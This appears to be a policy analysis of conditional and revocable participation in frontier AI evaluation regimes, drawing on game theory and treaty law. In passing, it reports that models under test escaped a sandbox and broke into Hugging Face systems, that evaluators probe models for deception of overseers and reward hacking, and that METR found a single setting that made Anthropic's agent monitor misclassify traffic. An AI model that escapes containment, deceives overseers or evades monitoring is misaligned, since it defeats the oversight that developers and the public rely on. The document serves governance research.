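# Conditional and provisional participation in international AI evaluation regimes

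## What provisional participation in AI evaluation means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these systems and do much of the testing they use to decide whether a system is fit for release. External evaluation is testing of a system, or of its developer's safety practices, by people the developer does not employ. An evaluation regime is the set of rules, bodies and agreements under which this testing takes place. No single regime covers the world. By December 2026 there were a few laws, some contracts between companies and testers, and several promises by companies and governments, many of which let whoever made them stop. Provisional participation means taking part with a right to stop, either for a trial period or before an obligation fully binds.

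### What outsiders test, and why anyone wants them

Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, or what a system could do if someone misused it or if it acted alone. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams tested GPT-5's ability to hack offensively, plan laboratory work, work alone for long stretches and deceive its overseers. Other evaluations test alignment, which is whether a system pursues what its developer intends. This is a separate question because a system may be able to deceive but never do it. Evaluators look for failures such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. They also test safeguards, meaning the refusals, monitors and sealed test environments that should hold even if the model misbehaves.

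Internal practices are the newest object of evaluation and the hardest to examine from outside. Developers now use their strongest models to write their own code and run their own experiments, so it matters a good deal who monitors those models and what happens after an alert. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, that METR found a single software setting that, when changed, caused the system to misclassify agent traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR thought the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

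An evaluator who works this way is an embedded evaluator, meaning an external evaluator inside a developer with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues require at least the access of an employee who does similar risk work, but the term is already used more loosely. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit laboratory Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although its staff will sit in OpenAI's offices.

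The evaluators come from government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from non-profits such as METR and Transluce, and from commercial firms. Each kind of evaluator depends on someone else. A government institute belongs to a state that other states may not trust, a non-profit usually needs the developer's permission to get useful access, and a commercial auditor relies on its fees. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work itself. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

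The most obvious reason to involve outsiders is that a developer has a stake in the results when it evaluates its own work. Outsiders also know things that the developer's staff do not, for instance about biology or network security, and think of attacks that the staff miss. Rivals, governments and the public have no other way to check a company's claims about itself. Incidents in 2026 strengthened the case for outside evaluation. In July, for example, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sealed environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

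Outside testing has limits, however willing the developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results mean much beyond the settings of the test. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a clean financial audit, even when a developer joins a regime in full and is tested under the best terms.

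### Three relations

News reports tend to run three kinds of participation together, though different things can go wrong in each.

A developer and an evaluator agree by contract which models the evaluator sees, which staff it may question and what it may publish. When the two are in different countries, a second legal system also applies. The evaluator may carry home knowledge that the developer's government regards as strategic, and a court in either country may demand the evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues cite a domestic example of such a demand, in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its systems.

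A developer and a government are in different positions because the government can turn a request into a law. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed with the Trump administration to share early versions of their models before release, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation leading the tests. Here "international" usually refers to a foreign government. Its citizens use the model and bear some of the risk, but the developer's laboratories are outside its territory, so its main leverage is access to its market. A pledge that American companies make in Washington is domestic in form, but every country that uses their systems also relies on it.

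No higher authority can compel a state without its consent, and evaluation between states still consists mostly of talks and shared methods. Ten members run the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance on good practice. The United States and China have opened a dialogue on AI. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying he expects the two countries to use it to exchange testing practices.

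States also face the problem that companies hold what they are promising. The policy analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that before the US and Chinese governments could warn each other of serious incidents, each would need a domestic system that requires its own companies to report them. A promise between states about evaluation likewise depends on what each state can get from its developers. Long-established inspection regimes have also had to make concessions. For example, a state must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to its nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets.

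### Time-limited, revocable, conditional, non-binding

People often call all of these arrangements "voluntary". The word can mean that a party was free to join, that it is free to leave, or that breaking its commitments has no legal consequences. It is therefore useful to have four more precise terms.

A commitment is time-limited if it ends on a set date or after a set period without anyone having to act. It is revocable if a party may choose to end it. It is conditional if it takes effect or stays in effect only while a stated fact holds, often that others do the same. It is non-binding if breaking it has no legal consequence.

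An agreement can have any one of the four properties without the others, as an invented example shows. A developer, Tarn, signs a contract with a foreign government's testing institute. The only working sentence requires Tarn to give the institute two weeks with every new model before release. The contract has no end date, no right to leave and no condition, and a court can award damages if Tarn withholds a model. (Courts in many countries would read a right to leave into a contract without an end date, but this example assumes that the court would not.) The contract therefore has none of the four properties. Each variation below adds a single sentence to this original contract.

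- "This agreement ends on 31 December 2028." The commitment is now time-limited and nothing else. Until that day Tarn cannot leave, whatever its rivals do, and a court will hold it to its word.
- "Tarn may end this agreement on 90 days' notice." Now it is revocable. It might run for decades, and it binds Tarn fully for as long as it runs, the 90 days included.
- "Tarn owes access only while its largest rival gives the institute the same." Now it is conditional. Tarn cannot walk out because it has changed its mind. The duty lapses only if the rival stops, which Tarn does not control.
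- "This document creates no legal obligations." Now it is non-binding, although on its face Tarn has promised access for ever and without conditions.

If Tarn leaves a revocable agreement by giving its 90 days' notice, it has kept the agreement, whereas dropping a non-binding promise breaks the promise. That difference matters if Tarn cares at all about its reputation. The two versions are easy to confuse because under either one Tarn can leave within a few months without paying anyone.

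A condition can also amount to a right to leave if its wording lets the participant decide whether it is met. A commitment that lasts "while Tarn considers that access is safe" is in effect revocable, because the judgment is left to Tarn. Others can check a condition such as "while the rival gives the same access".

Time limits and rights of exit also differ in who has to act. When a fixed term ends, those who want evaluation to continue must negotiate again, and a developer can let the arrangement lapse by doing nothing. To use a right of exit, a developer has to announce that it is leaving, and perhaps explain why.

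Real commitments mix the four. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is limited to six weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, a promise that had no condition about rivals and no legal force.

### The arrangements in being

The broadest promise by developers among the entries below is the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety controls that President Trump and six US technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. OpenAI's pilots followed in November, and the terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)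 include four months on site for a team of six. In the column on who can end an arrangement, "presumably" marks an answer inferred from the arrangement being voluntary.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Law, contract or pledge | Who can end it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded pilots | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Contract | Transluce's ends by itself after six weeks, Apollo's after four months | Transluce; Apollo Research |
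| Anthropic's embedded evaluator | Anthropic and Accenture | Paid engagement, following a pledge | Presumably either company | Tom's Guide |
| US pre-release testing | Google, Microsoft and xAI with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Agreement with government | Presumably either side | GigaLaw |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, with the US president | Pledge | Any signatory, at no legal cost | Hindustan Times |
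| Illinois SB 315 (yearly independent audit) | Large frontier developers and the auditors they hire | Law | The state's legislature | Charnock and colleagues |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary code under a law, the EU AI Act | A signatory can drop the code, but not the Act | Charnock and colleagues |
| International Network | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Cooperation and guidance | Presumably each member, for itself | AISI |
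| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Political pledge | Presumably either government | Sputnik; VOA |

Only the Illinois and EU entries are based on a statute, and neither is an agreement between countries. In most of the other entries, a participant can stop or decline to renew without breaking any law.

### Why easy exit cuts both ways

Developers have reason to avoid evaluators, who may find something embarrassing or something a plaintiff can use. Charnock and colleagues note that as long as embedded assessment is voluntary, it may expose well-meaning companies to these risks and shield those that stay out, so that fewer join or those that do allow less access. One remedy they mention is an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the findings come out. With such a clause, joining carries little risk, and more developers will try it.

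Joining reveals little about a developer's safeguards if participants can withdraw before the results are published. Suppose five of ten developers have sound safeguards, five do not, and each knows its own condition. If every participant must publish whatever the evaluators find, the five with sound safeguards will sign and the others probably won't, so the public can learn a great deal from who signs. If any participant may withdraw before publication, all ten can sign safely, and signing no longer distinguishes them. The public could still learn from who stays until the report appears, but only if it knows who left, which a quiet exit conceals.

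The same reasoning applies to every discretion that a developer keeps for itself, and much of the dispute over OpenAI's pilots concerns such discretion. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that they were admitted at all, but insisted that the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Both can be right, since OpenAI may well have been unwilling to admit the four evaluators on less guarded terms, and a developer with something to hide could have accepted many of the same terms. Transluce's undertaking to report publicly which access it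 asked for and which requests OpenAI declined recovers some of the lost information.

How much an arrangement proves depends on its details, which fall into six parts that Tarn's contract can illustrate. Entry covers who may join and whether anyone else has to join before the duties begin. The conditions are the facts on which Tarn's duty depends. Powers cover what the institute may see, demand and publish, and whether a bad result can delay a release. The timetable covers the dates of the tests, the length of any trial period and, most importantly, who sets them. Exit covers how Tarn leaves, how much notice it must give, and what it still owes afterwards. Enforcement covers what happens if Tarn remains a member but stops handing over its models.

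Each clause of a provisional agreement can look reasonable alone, but the clauses also have to fit together. Suppose Tarn releases a model every four months and may leave on 90 days' notice. It can give notice the day after one release and be free before the next, so it never has to submit a model it would rather the institute did not see.

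## When a promise that can be withdrawn is credible

Tarn has a four-month release cycle and a 90-day notice period, so it could leave after any launch without breaking its contract. Whether it would want to depends on what it would lose afterwards, which game theory has a standard way of working out. A commitment is credible if others can expect the promiser to keep it because keeping it serves the promiser better than breaking it. A promise may be credible without courts or penalties, though they can help.

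### The repeated game

Suppose Tarn and its largest rival have each promised to give outside evaluators every new model before release. Each quarter, each company either keeps the promise or secretly withholds its strongest model, which avoids some weeks of delay and hides awkward findings. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff R (the reward). If both cheat, each gets P (the punishment). If only one cheats, it gets T (the temptation) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff). When T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single quarter, Tarn does better by cheating, whatever its rival does, but both companies do better if they both keep the promise than if they both cheat.

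If Tarn and its rival play only once, both cheat. If they play every quarter, Tarn can lose the rival's later cooperation by cheating now. How much that matters depends on the discount factor d, the value today of a payoff of 1 next quarter. Suppose each company uses a strategy called a grim trigger, keeping the promise until it learns that the other has cheated and then cheating for good. The threat is believable because cheating is the best reply once each expects the other to cheat. Suppose also that the rival needs k quarters to discover a breach and respond.

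An honest Tarn collects R every quarter, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A cheating Tarn collects T for k quarters and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Honesty is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, and rearranging this gives the condition for keeping the promise:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right-hand side compares what Tarn gains by cheating with what it loses when the rival responds. The left-hand side is the weight Tarn gives today to everything after that response. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) proves the case k = 1 for two countries tempted to raise their trade barriers.

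If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9 per quarter, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, the promise is credible if the rival responds within six quarters, but not if it takes seven. Tarn's total payoff from honesty is 30, while its total payoff from cheating is 28.7 if the rival takes six quarters to respond and 30.9 if it takes seven.

The delay k includes the time needed for reporting and notice as well as detection. If evaluators visit twice a year and take a quarter to report their findings, and the rival must then give a quarter's notice before it can stop cooperating, a breach can run for four quarters before the rival responds. A long notice period therefore delays the injured party's response as well as the exit of a party that wants to leave.

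In this game, an open exit tempts Tarn much less than a secret breach. If Tarn gives notice the day after a launch, the rival hears of it and can give notice too. Both are then free at about the same time, and Tarn's payoff falls from 3 a quarter to 1 without its collecting the 5. So a right to withdraw need not make the promise less credible, provided that the exit is public and the rival can match it. The promise does become less credible when the rival can't match the exit, for instance because its own law requires the testing.

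The response doesn't have to be permanent either. If it comes after one quarter, two quarters of mutual cheating are enough to make the breach unprofitable with these payoffs, because Tarn gains 2 and then loses the equivalent of 3.4. Rosendorff and Milner credit George Downs and David Rocke with the point that shorter punishments can support cooperation. Shorter punishments are useful in AI evaluation because a suspicious result may be a fluke of the test, and permanent retaliation would be too harsh a response to a false alarm.

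### Why a known end is worse than an uncertain one

Now suppose both companies know that the arrangement stops for good after its eighth quarter. In the eighth quarter they have no future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. In the seventh, each knows that the other will cheat in the eighth whatever it does, so both cheat then as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, so both cheat from the first quarter on, however close d is to 1.

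Fixed-term trials can still be worthwhile. Cooperation unravels only if both sides reason all the way back from the last quarter, expect each other to do the same, and have nothing outside the game that depends on their conduct. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research have fixed lengths, but OpenAI will want to deal with evaluators, customers and governments after they end. The unravelling also requires T to exceed R in the last quarter, which may not hold if cheating is dangerous for the cheat. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. A race to build them may have this payoff structure, but a decision to use them against a country that can strike back is a different game.

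A known end date can undermine an agreement even if no one breaches it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power used in training and lapses on a fixed date. Developers confident that governments won't renew it could spend the time before it expires preparing to expand. Under an evaluation regime, a developer could similarly hold back its riskiest model until after the evaluators leave.

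An uncertain end is much less harmful. Suppose the arrangement has a 90% chance of renewal each quarter, regardless of what anyone has done. If it ends, what follows is the same whether Tarn was honest or cheated, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A payoff next quarter now counts only if the arrangement survives, so the effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Since 0.81^3 is about 0.53 and 0.81^4 is about 0.43, the longest tolerable delay falls from six quarters to three. The limit is still three quarters if renewal is instead decided once a year, with a 66% chance each time.

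If the rival can respond within one quarter, Tarn does better by keeping its word for as long as the arrangement runs, even if the chance of renewal each quarter is only 56%. At those odds, the arrangement has less than a 10% chance of lasting a year. Slow detection is a greater threat to a regime than doubt about its future.

Renewal gives a stronger incentive if it depends on conduct, because a developer that wants another term then has a reason to behave well in the last quarter of the current one. But an evaluator who is paid by the term also wants the renewal, and may be lenient with the developer to get it.

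### Why build in a way out

Long commitments look better in the arithmetic so far, but many negotiators insist on short ones. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) offers a reason. States first bargain over which deal to make, then face the prisoner's dilemma of enforcing it. The more they value the future, the easier enforcement becomes, but the harder they bargain, because they may have to live with the terms for a long time. A high d can therefore delay cooperation. If two countries expected their first testing protocol to be permanent, each would have good reason to hold out for years over whose methods it used.

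*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model in which parties are uncertain how an agreement will divide its gains. They learn about the division from experience and can then renegotiate. The greater the uncertainty, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement didn't cause, weakens their reason to want this because it makes experience less informative.

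Her example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The initial American draft of 1965 gave it an indefinite term. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the United States' European allies demanded the original 25-year term because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that, besides uncertainty, the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate significantly affects treaty length.

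AI evaluation involves a lot of the uncertainty Koremenos describes. Nobody knows in advance whether joint testing would expose more of American developers' secrets than of Chinese developers', or whether it would mostly slow down the leader. A trial could show this, but its results would be noisy, since a year without an accident might mean that the evaluators prevented one or that none would have happened anyway. The two sides can use a six-week pilot to check whether the passwords work and whether staff answer questions, but they won't learn much from it about who gains over several generations of models.

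Learning also has a drawback. In *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025) study agreements that any party can leave at any moment and that favour one party, though nobody knows which until disputes arise. They have arrangements such as the World Trade Organization in mind. In such an agreement, a party may learn during a trial that it should leave.

Rosendorff and Milner prefer escape clauses, which let a country suspend its obligations for a while without violating or abandoning the agreement. They consider sunset provisions and planned renegotiations more burdensome, and they find escape clauses most useful where leaders can't predict the political pressure they will face at home. Using the clause must also carry a penalty, large enough to keep governments from invoking it so often that the agreement achieves little, but small enough that a government under severe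 pressure will use it rather than abandon the agreement.

Tarn's payoffs illustrate both limits. If a breach comes to light after one quarter, Tarn loses 2 in every later quarter, which is worth 18 today. Cheating in a normal quarter gains it only 2, so it stays honest. Then a competitor launches a spectacular product, and releasing at once without tests becomes worth 25 to Tarn that quarter instead of 5. Cheating now gains Tarn 22, which exceeds the loss of 18, so it breaks its promise. Now add a clause that lets Tarn openly skip one evaluation, for a price, and remain a member. Tarn won't use the clause in a normal quarter if the price is above 2, and in the emergency it would rather pay than cheat and lose the arrangement if the price is below 18. The example assumes that such emergencies are too rare to change the value of the future. Rosendorff and Milner point out that nobody has to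 force the payment, because an institution only needs to confirm publicly that the country using the clause has paid.

Their evidence from trade fits this. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments invoked the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping measures, which were less burdensome, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Negotiators later made the main clause less burdensome by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of its use.

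Arms control treaties mostly lack escape clauses, although some allow withdrawal or have an end date. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders meet fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade. Frontier AI seems closer to trade in this respect, since developers face sudden commercial pressure every few months. But a government can lower a tariff again the next year, while a developer that publishes an untested model's weights can't recall them. An escape clause for evaluation would probably have to cover delays and reduced access, but not irreversible releases.

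### Which acts of joining cost something

This assumes that the rival knows Tarn's payoffs. In practice, the rival has to guess whether Tarn would keep such a promise, and Tarn will claim to be reliable whether it is or not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their commitments credible. They can tie their hands, which carries no immediate penalty but exposes them to one later, typically from voters, if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

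Later work has complicated both results. Branislav Slantchev pointed out that mobilisation is expensive and also improves the chance of winning, so it combines the two kinds of signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reports that bluffing can occur in Slantchev's model. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future, such as the upkeep of a base. Reducible costs are payments made now that the sender can recover by keeping its promise. In his experiments, reducible costs made a promise more believable even when they were low, whereas the other signals did so only when their costs were high.

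Martin's own model concerns joining an institution, which is similar to a trial. A state may be reliable or unreliable, and existing members can't tell which. In an invented example that fits her conditions, cooperation is worth 7 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one. Either could join and then cheat, gaining 10 but losing 6 to a penalty, for a net gain of 4. With free entry, both kinds of state join, and the unreliable one cheats. With an entry cost of 5, the reliable state still gains 2, while the unreliable one would lose 1 by joining to cheat, so it stays out. Below 4 the unreliable state would still join, and above 7 neither would. The useful range is therefore narrow, and members have to set the cost without knowing the figures.

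Martin also cites Jana von Stein's study of a clause of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which states agree not to interfere with certain currency payments. Von Stein concluded that the states that accepted the clause would have found compliance easy anyway, and that the legal commitment had little effect of its own. Similarly, if only developers with good safeguards join an AI evaluation regime, membership would show who has good safeguards, but the regime would not have made anyone safer.

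CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI policy in 2023. It classified public commitments to test models as tying hands, spending on test facilities as a sunk cost, and sustained verification as an installment cost. The table applies the same classification to steps a developer might take in a trial.

| Act during a trial | Kind of cost | What leaving undoes |
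|---|---|---|
| Announcing an intention to take part | Almost none | Everything |
| Promising named tests by a named date | Tied hands | The obligation, at some cost in reputation |
| Paying for the evaluators' staff and desks | Sunk, with installments if the contract runs on | Only spending not yet owed |
| Handing over internal documents | Sunk, through lost secrecy | Future access, but not what evaluators have learned |
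| Letting evaluators publish without a veto | Depends on what they find | Nothing already published |
| Installing monitoring equipment | Sunk, with installments for upkeep | The monitoring, though others can see that it has stopped |
| Paying a deposit it forfeits by leaving early | Reducible | Nothing, and the developer also loses the deposit |

Game theorists call this kind of announcement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up almost nothing by making it, whether or not they mean it. A dated promise is better because outsiders can check it. Zvi Mowshowitz imposed a small cost of the kind Fearon describes when he compared the access in OpenAI's pilots with what Sam Altman had pledged in September. He could do this only because Altman's pledge was specific enough to compare.

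A large developer can pay for a six-week pilot whether its safeguards are good or bad, so the payment doesn't show which it has. But publishing the findings distinguishes developers with good safeguards from those with bad ones, as in the earlier example of the ten developers, so long as nobody can withdraw before publication.

Disclosed documents also shorten k. Evaluators who learned about a developer's infrastructure during a trial, as METR did at Anthropic, will know where to look next time. So a trial can make later promises more believable even if the developer signs nothing further, though the knowledge goes out of date as the developer rebuilds its systems. Monitoring equipment can also shorten k by exposing breaches that would otherwise be hidden. Some researchers want hardware that enforces the rules automatically, which would remove the developer's choice of whether to comply.

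States are unlikely to volunteer for the more burdensome commitments in the table. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments avoid tying their hands and keep exits open, rather than routinely binding themselves to gain credibility. If he is right, a government that joins an evaluation regime with a generous exit clause is behaving normally, and its rivals can infer little about its intentions from the clause.

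### When one breach could pay for everything

Holding T at 5 may be unrealistic, because getting ahead may become worth far more as AI systems become more powerful. A short breach could then make up for everything the cheat loses later. Under the formula, the rival has six quarters to respond when T is 5, three when T is 8, and one when T is 20. When T is above 21, even a one-quarter delay is too long.

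The promise can remain credible as T grows, because evaluators can check more often and respond sooner. At T = 40, it still holds if the response comes within half a quarter, or about six weeks. For any finite T, a short enough delay keeps the promise credible. The objection becomes much more serious if the breaching party gains something that no later response can take away.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the extreme case of a state with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Sunk costs don't make the promise credible, because a state that plans to abuse its power gains even more than an honest one from being trusted in the meantime,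 so it will accept the same costs. Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds everything the state could gain, and a state that no longer needs other countries has little reason to fear their disapproval. They add that intentions can change once great power is within reach, so even a signal that was honest when sent may not stay true.

Suppose the rival responds after one quarter, but with probability w Tarn is beyond its reach by then. If Tarn can then go on collecting 5 a quarter, it gains by cheating once w is above 44%. If being beyond reach is worth 20 a quarter, 9% is enough. With stakes of that size, even a small w can make the promise no longer credible, and faster detection helps only if it also reduces w.

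Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model the same problem for two powers that have agreed to restrict AI development. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the first to cheat wins) < 1

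If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds unless the first to cheat has at least about a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance near 50%. As the paper acknowledges, the result is very sensitive to the value of winning. With the same 10% risk, once winning is worth more than about 2.2, a state gains by cheating even with a 50% chance of winning, so even perfect detection would not preserve the agreement. The paper estimates that winning would be worth between 2 and 10 to a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity. It uses 1.5 because it assumes that states care less about gains beyond what they already hold. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that in advance.

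States may also race out of fear. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that in a winner-takes-all game they will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. This claim concerns S, which doesn't appear in the condition for keeping the promise because that condition assumes each side expects the other to keep its word. Once there is doubt, S matters a great deal. Suppose Tarn thinks its rival may have been planning to cheat from the start, and would need a quarter to find out. If S is 0, Tarn does better to begin honestly if it thinks the rival is at least 6% likely to be honest. If S is −50, that threshold rises to 76%. Better verification helps with this fear by shortening the time an honest party is exposed. But it "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* puts it,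 so it doesn't help if one side simply prefers the race.

The objection defeats a promise about evaluation only if avoiding the evaluators makes the developer meaningfully faster and the time saved is decisive. A developer that cheats for three months saves only the time that testing would have taken, which is currently a matter of weeks. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, and that lead has not placed the United States beyond China's reach, so a few weeks would have to matter much more than several months do now. This could happen if AI systems sped up the research that produces their successors, so that a small lead grew by itself. Patell and Guest treat such compounding as possible, but they also stress that a decisive advantage may not be technically achievable, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation,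 to a level it could accept.

The cheat would also have to believe all this at the time, with enough confidence to risk catastrophe and give up the benefits of cooperation. Uncertainty makes cheating less tempting. Patell and Guest argue that it also makes rivals easier to reassure, because a rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is coming needs less convincing.

On present evidence, the objection is weak against a regime of short pre-release tests that cannot stop a launch. It is considerably stronger against a regime that could hold back a developer's best model for months, because the developer would gain those months by cheating. Unfortunately, the second kind of regime would also do the most to prevent a dangerous release.

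## How treaties let states join on trial

States that hesitate over a long commitment can sometimes try a treaty out first through provisional application, which means applying the treaty before it is in force for them. The legal basis is Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties are made, applied and ended. The article is only two paragraphs long, and the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, supplies much of the detail it leaves out. The guide is not binding, but most of it describes existing law. Provisional application is common. Of 59 treaties concluded under the Economic Community of West African States, only 11 did not provide for it.

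### Article 25, step by step

A state normally signs a treaty, obtains any approval its constitution requires, and then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound. A treaty with many parties may also need a set number of ratifications before it takes effect. Provisional application lets states apply the whole treaty, or an agreed part of it, in the meantime.

Provisional application starts with an agreement between states. Many treaties contain a clause on it, which may cover every signatory or let each one opt in or out. If the treaty has no such clause, the states can agree in a separate treaty or by a resolution at a conference. One state can also declare that it will apply the treaty provisionally, but the International Law Commission requires the others to accept this expressly. In practice, states have been less strict. In 2013 Syria announced that it would provisionally apply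 the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no such clause, and neither the members nor the organisation that runs the convention objected. Under the Commission's rule, their silence would not have been enough, and a government could not provisionally apply an AI treaty just by announcing that it would.

A treaty is just as binding during the trial as it would be afterward, though the duty may be temporary. A state that breaks a provisionally applied treaty violates international law and cannot use its own legislation as an excuse. States can, however, agree to weaker terms. Free trade agreements of the European Free Trade Association, for instance, allow provisional application only if a country's constitutional or legal requirements permit it.

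A trial usually ends when the treaty enters into force and the trial becomes membership. A state that wants to stop notifies the others that it does not intend to become a party. Article 25 sets no notice period, so an exit can take effect as soon as the others receive the notice. This default spares an injured party a long wait, but it also lets a state leave overnight. The Commission considered borrowing a notice period from the rules on withdrawing from treaties and decided against it, partly to keep provisional application flexible. A state can also stop while still planning to join later, or suspend the treaty only towards a state that has seriously breached it and resume when the breach has been put right. Rights and duties that arose before the exit survive unless the states have agreed otherwise.

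Trials vary widely in length. The trade agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom applied provisionally for four months in 2021, including one extension, before entering into force. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 1994 never fully entered into force. Its members extended it several times, and Guatemala, Mexico, Nigeria and Poland joined during the extensions.

Several other arrangements look like provisional application from outside but create different duties.

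| Arrangement | What the state owes | How it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | Not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying | It makes clear that it will not ratify |
| Observer status | Usually nothing beyond the rules of the meeting | It stops attending |
| Interim agreement | Everything in a separate, usually narrower, agreement | By that agreement's own terms, often a fixed end date |
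| Voluntary application | Nothing in law, though it acts as if the treaty bound it | It stops |
| Provisional application | The treaty, or the agreed part of it | By notice, with immediate effect unless the states agreed otherwise |

An observer at a joint testing exercise can learn how others test without giving them access to its own models. An interim agreement can impose real obligations. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, froze the number of missile launchers for five years while the two sides negotiated further. Terminology varies, and some treaties use "interim application" to mean provisional application.

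### Iran and the Additional Protocol

Iran has twice applied an inspection agreement called the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, once voluntarily and once provisionally. Since 1974, a binding safeguards agreement has let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material that Iran declares. When Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, the IAEA explained that such a protocol requires a state to declare more of its activities and gives inspectors broader access to sites. This helps inspectors look for nuclear material and activities that the state has not declared.

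Iran signed the Additional Protocol under pressure, after inspectors had learned of nearly two decades of concealed nuclear work. IAEA records show that in September 2003 the agency's Board of Governors called on Iran to ratify the Protocol and to start acting under it immediately to build confidence. Iran never ratified it, but until February 2006 it acted "as if the Additional Protocol were in force" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2006). Inspectors gained access to activities that involve no nuclear material, such as research on laser enrichment and the manufacture of parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran also let them into some military sites, which went beyond the Protocol. By Iran's count, inspectors spent around 2,000 person-days in the country over three years.

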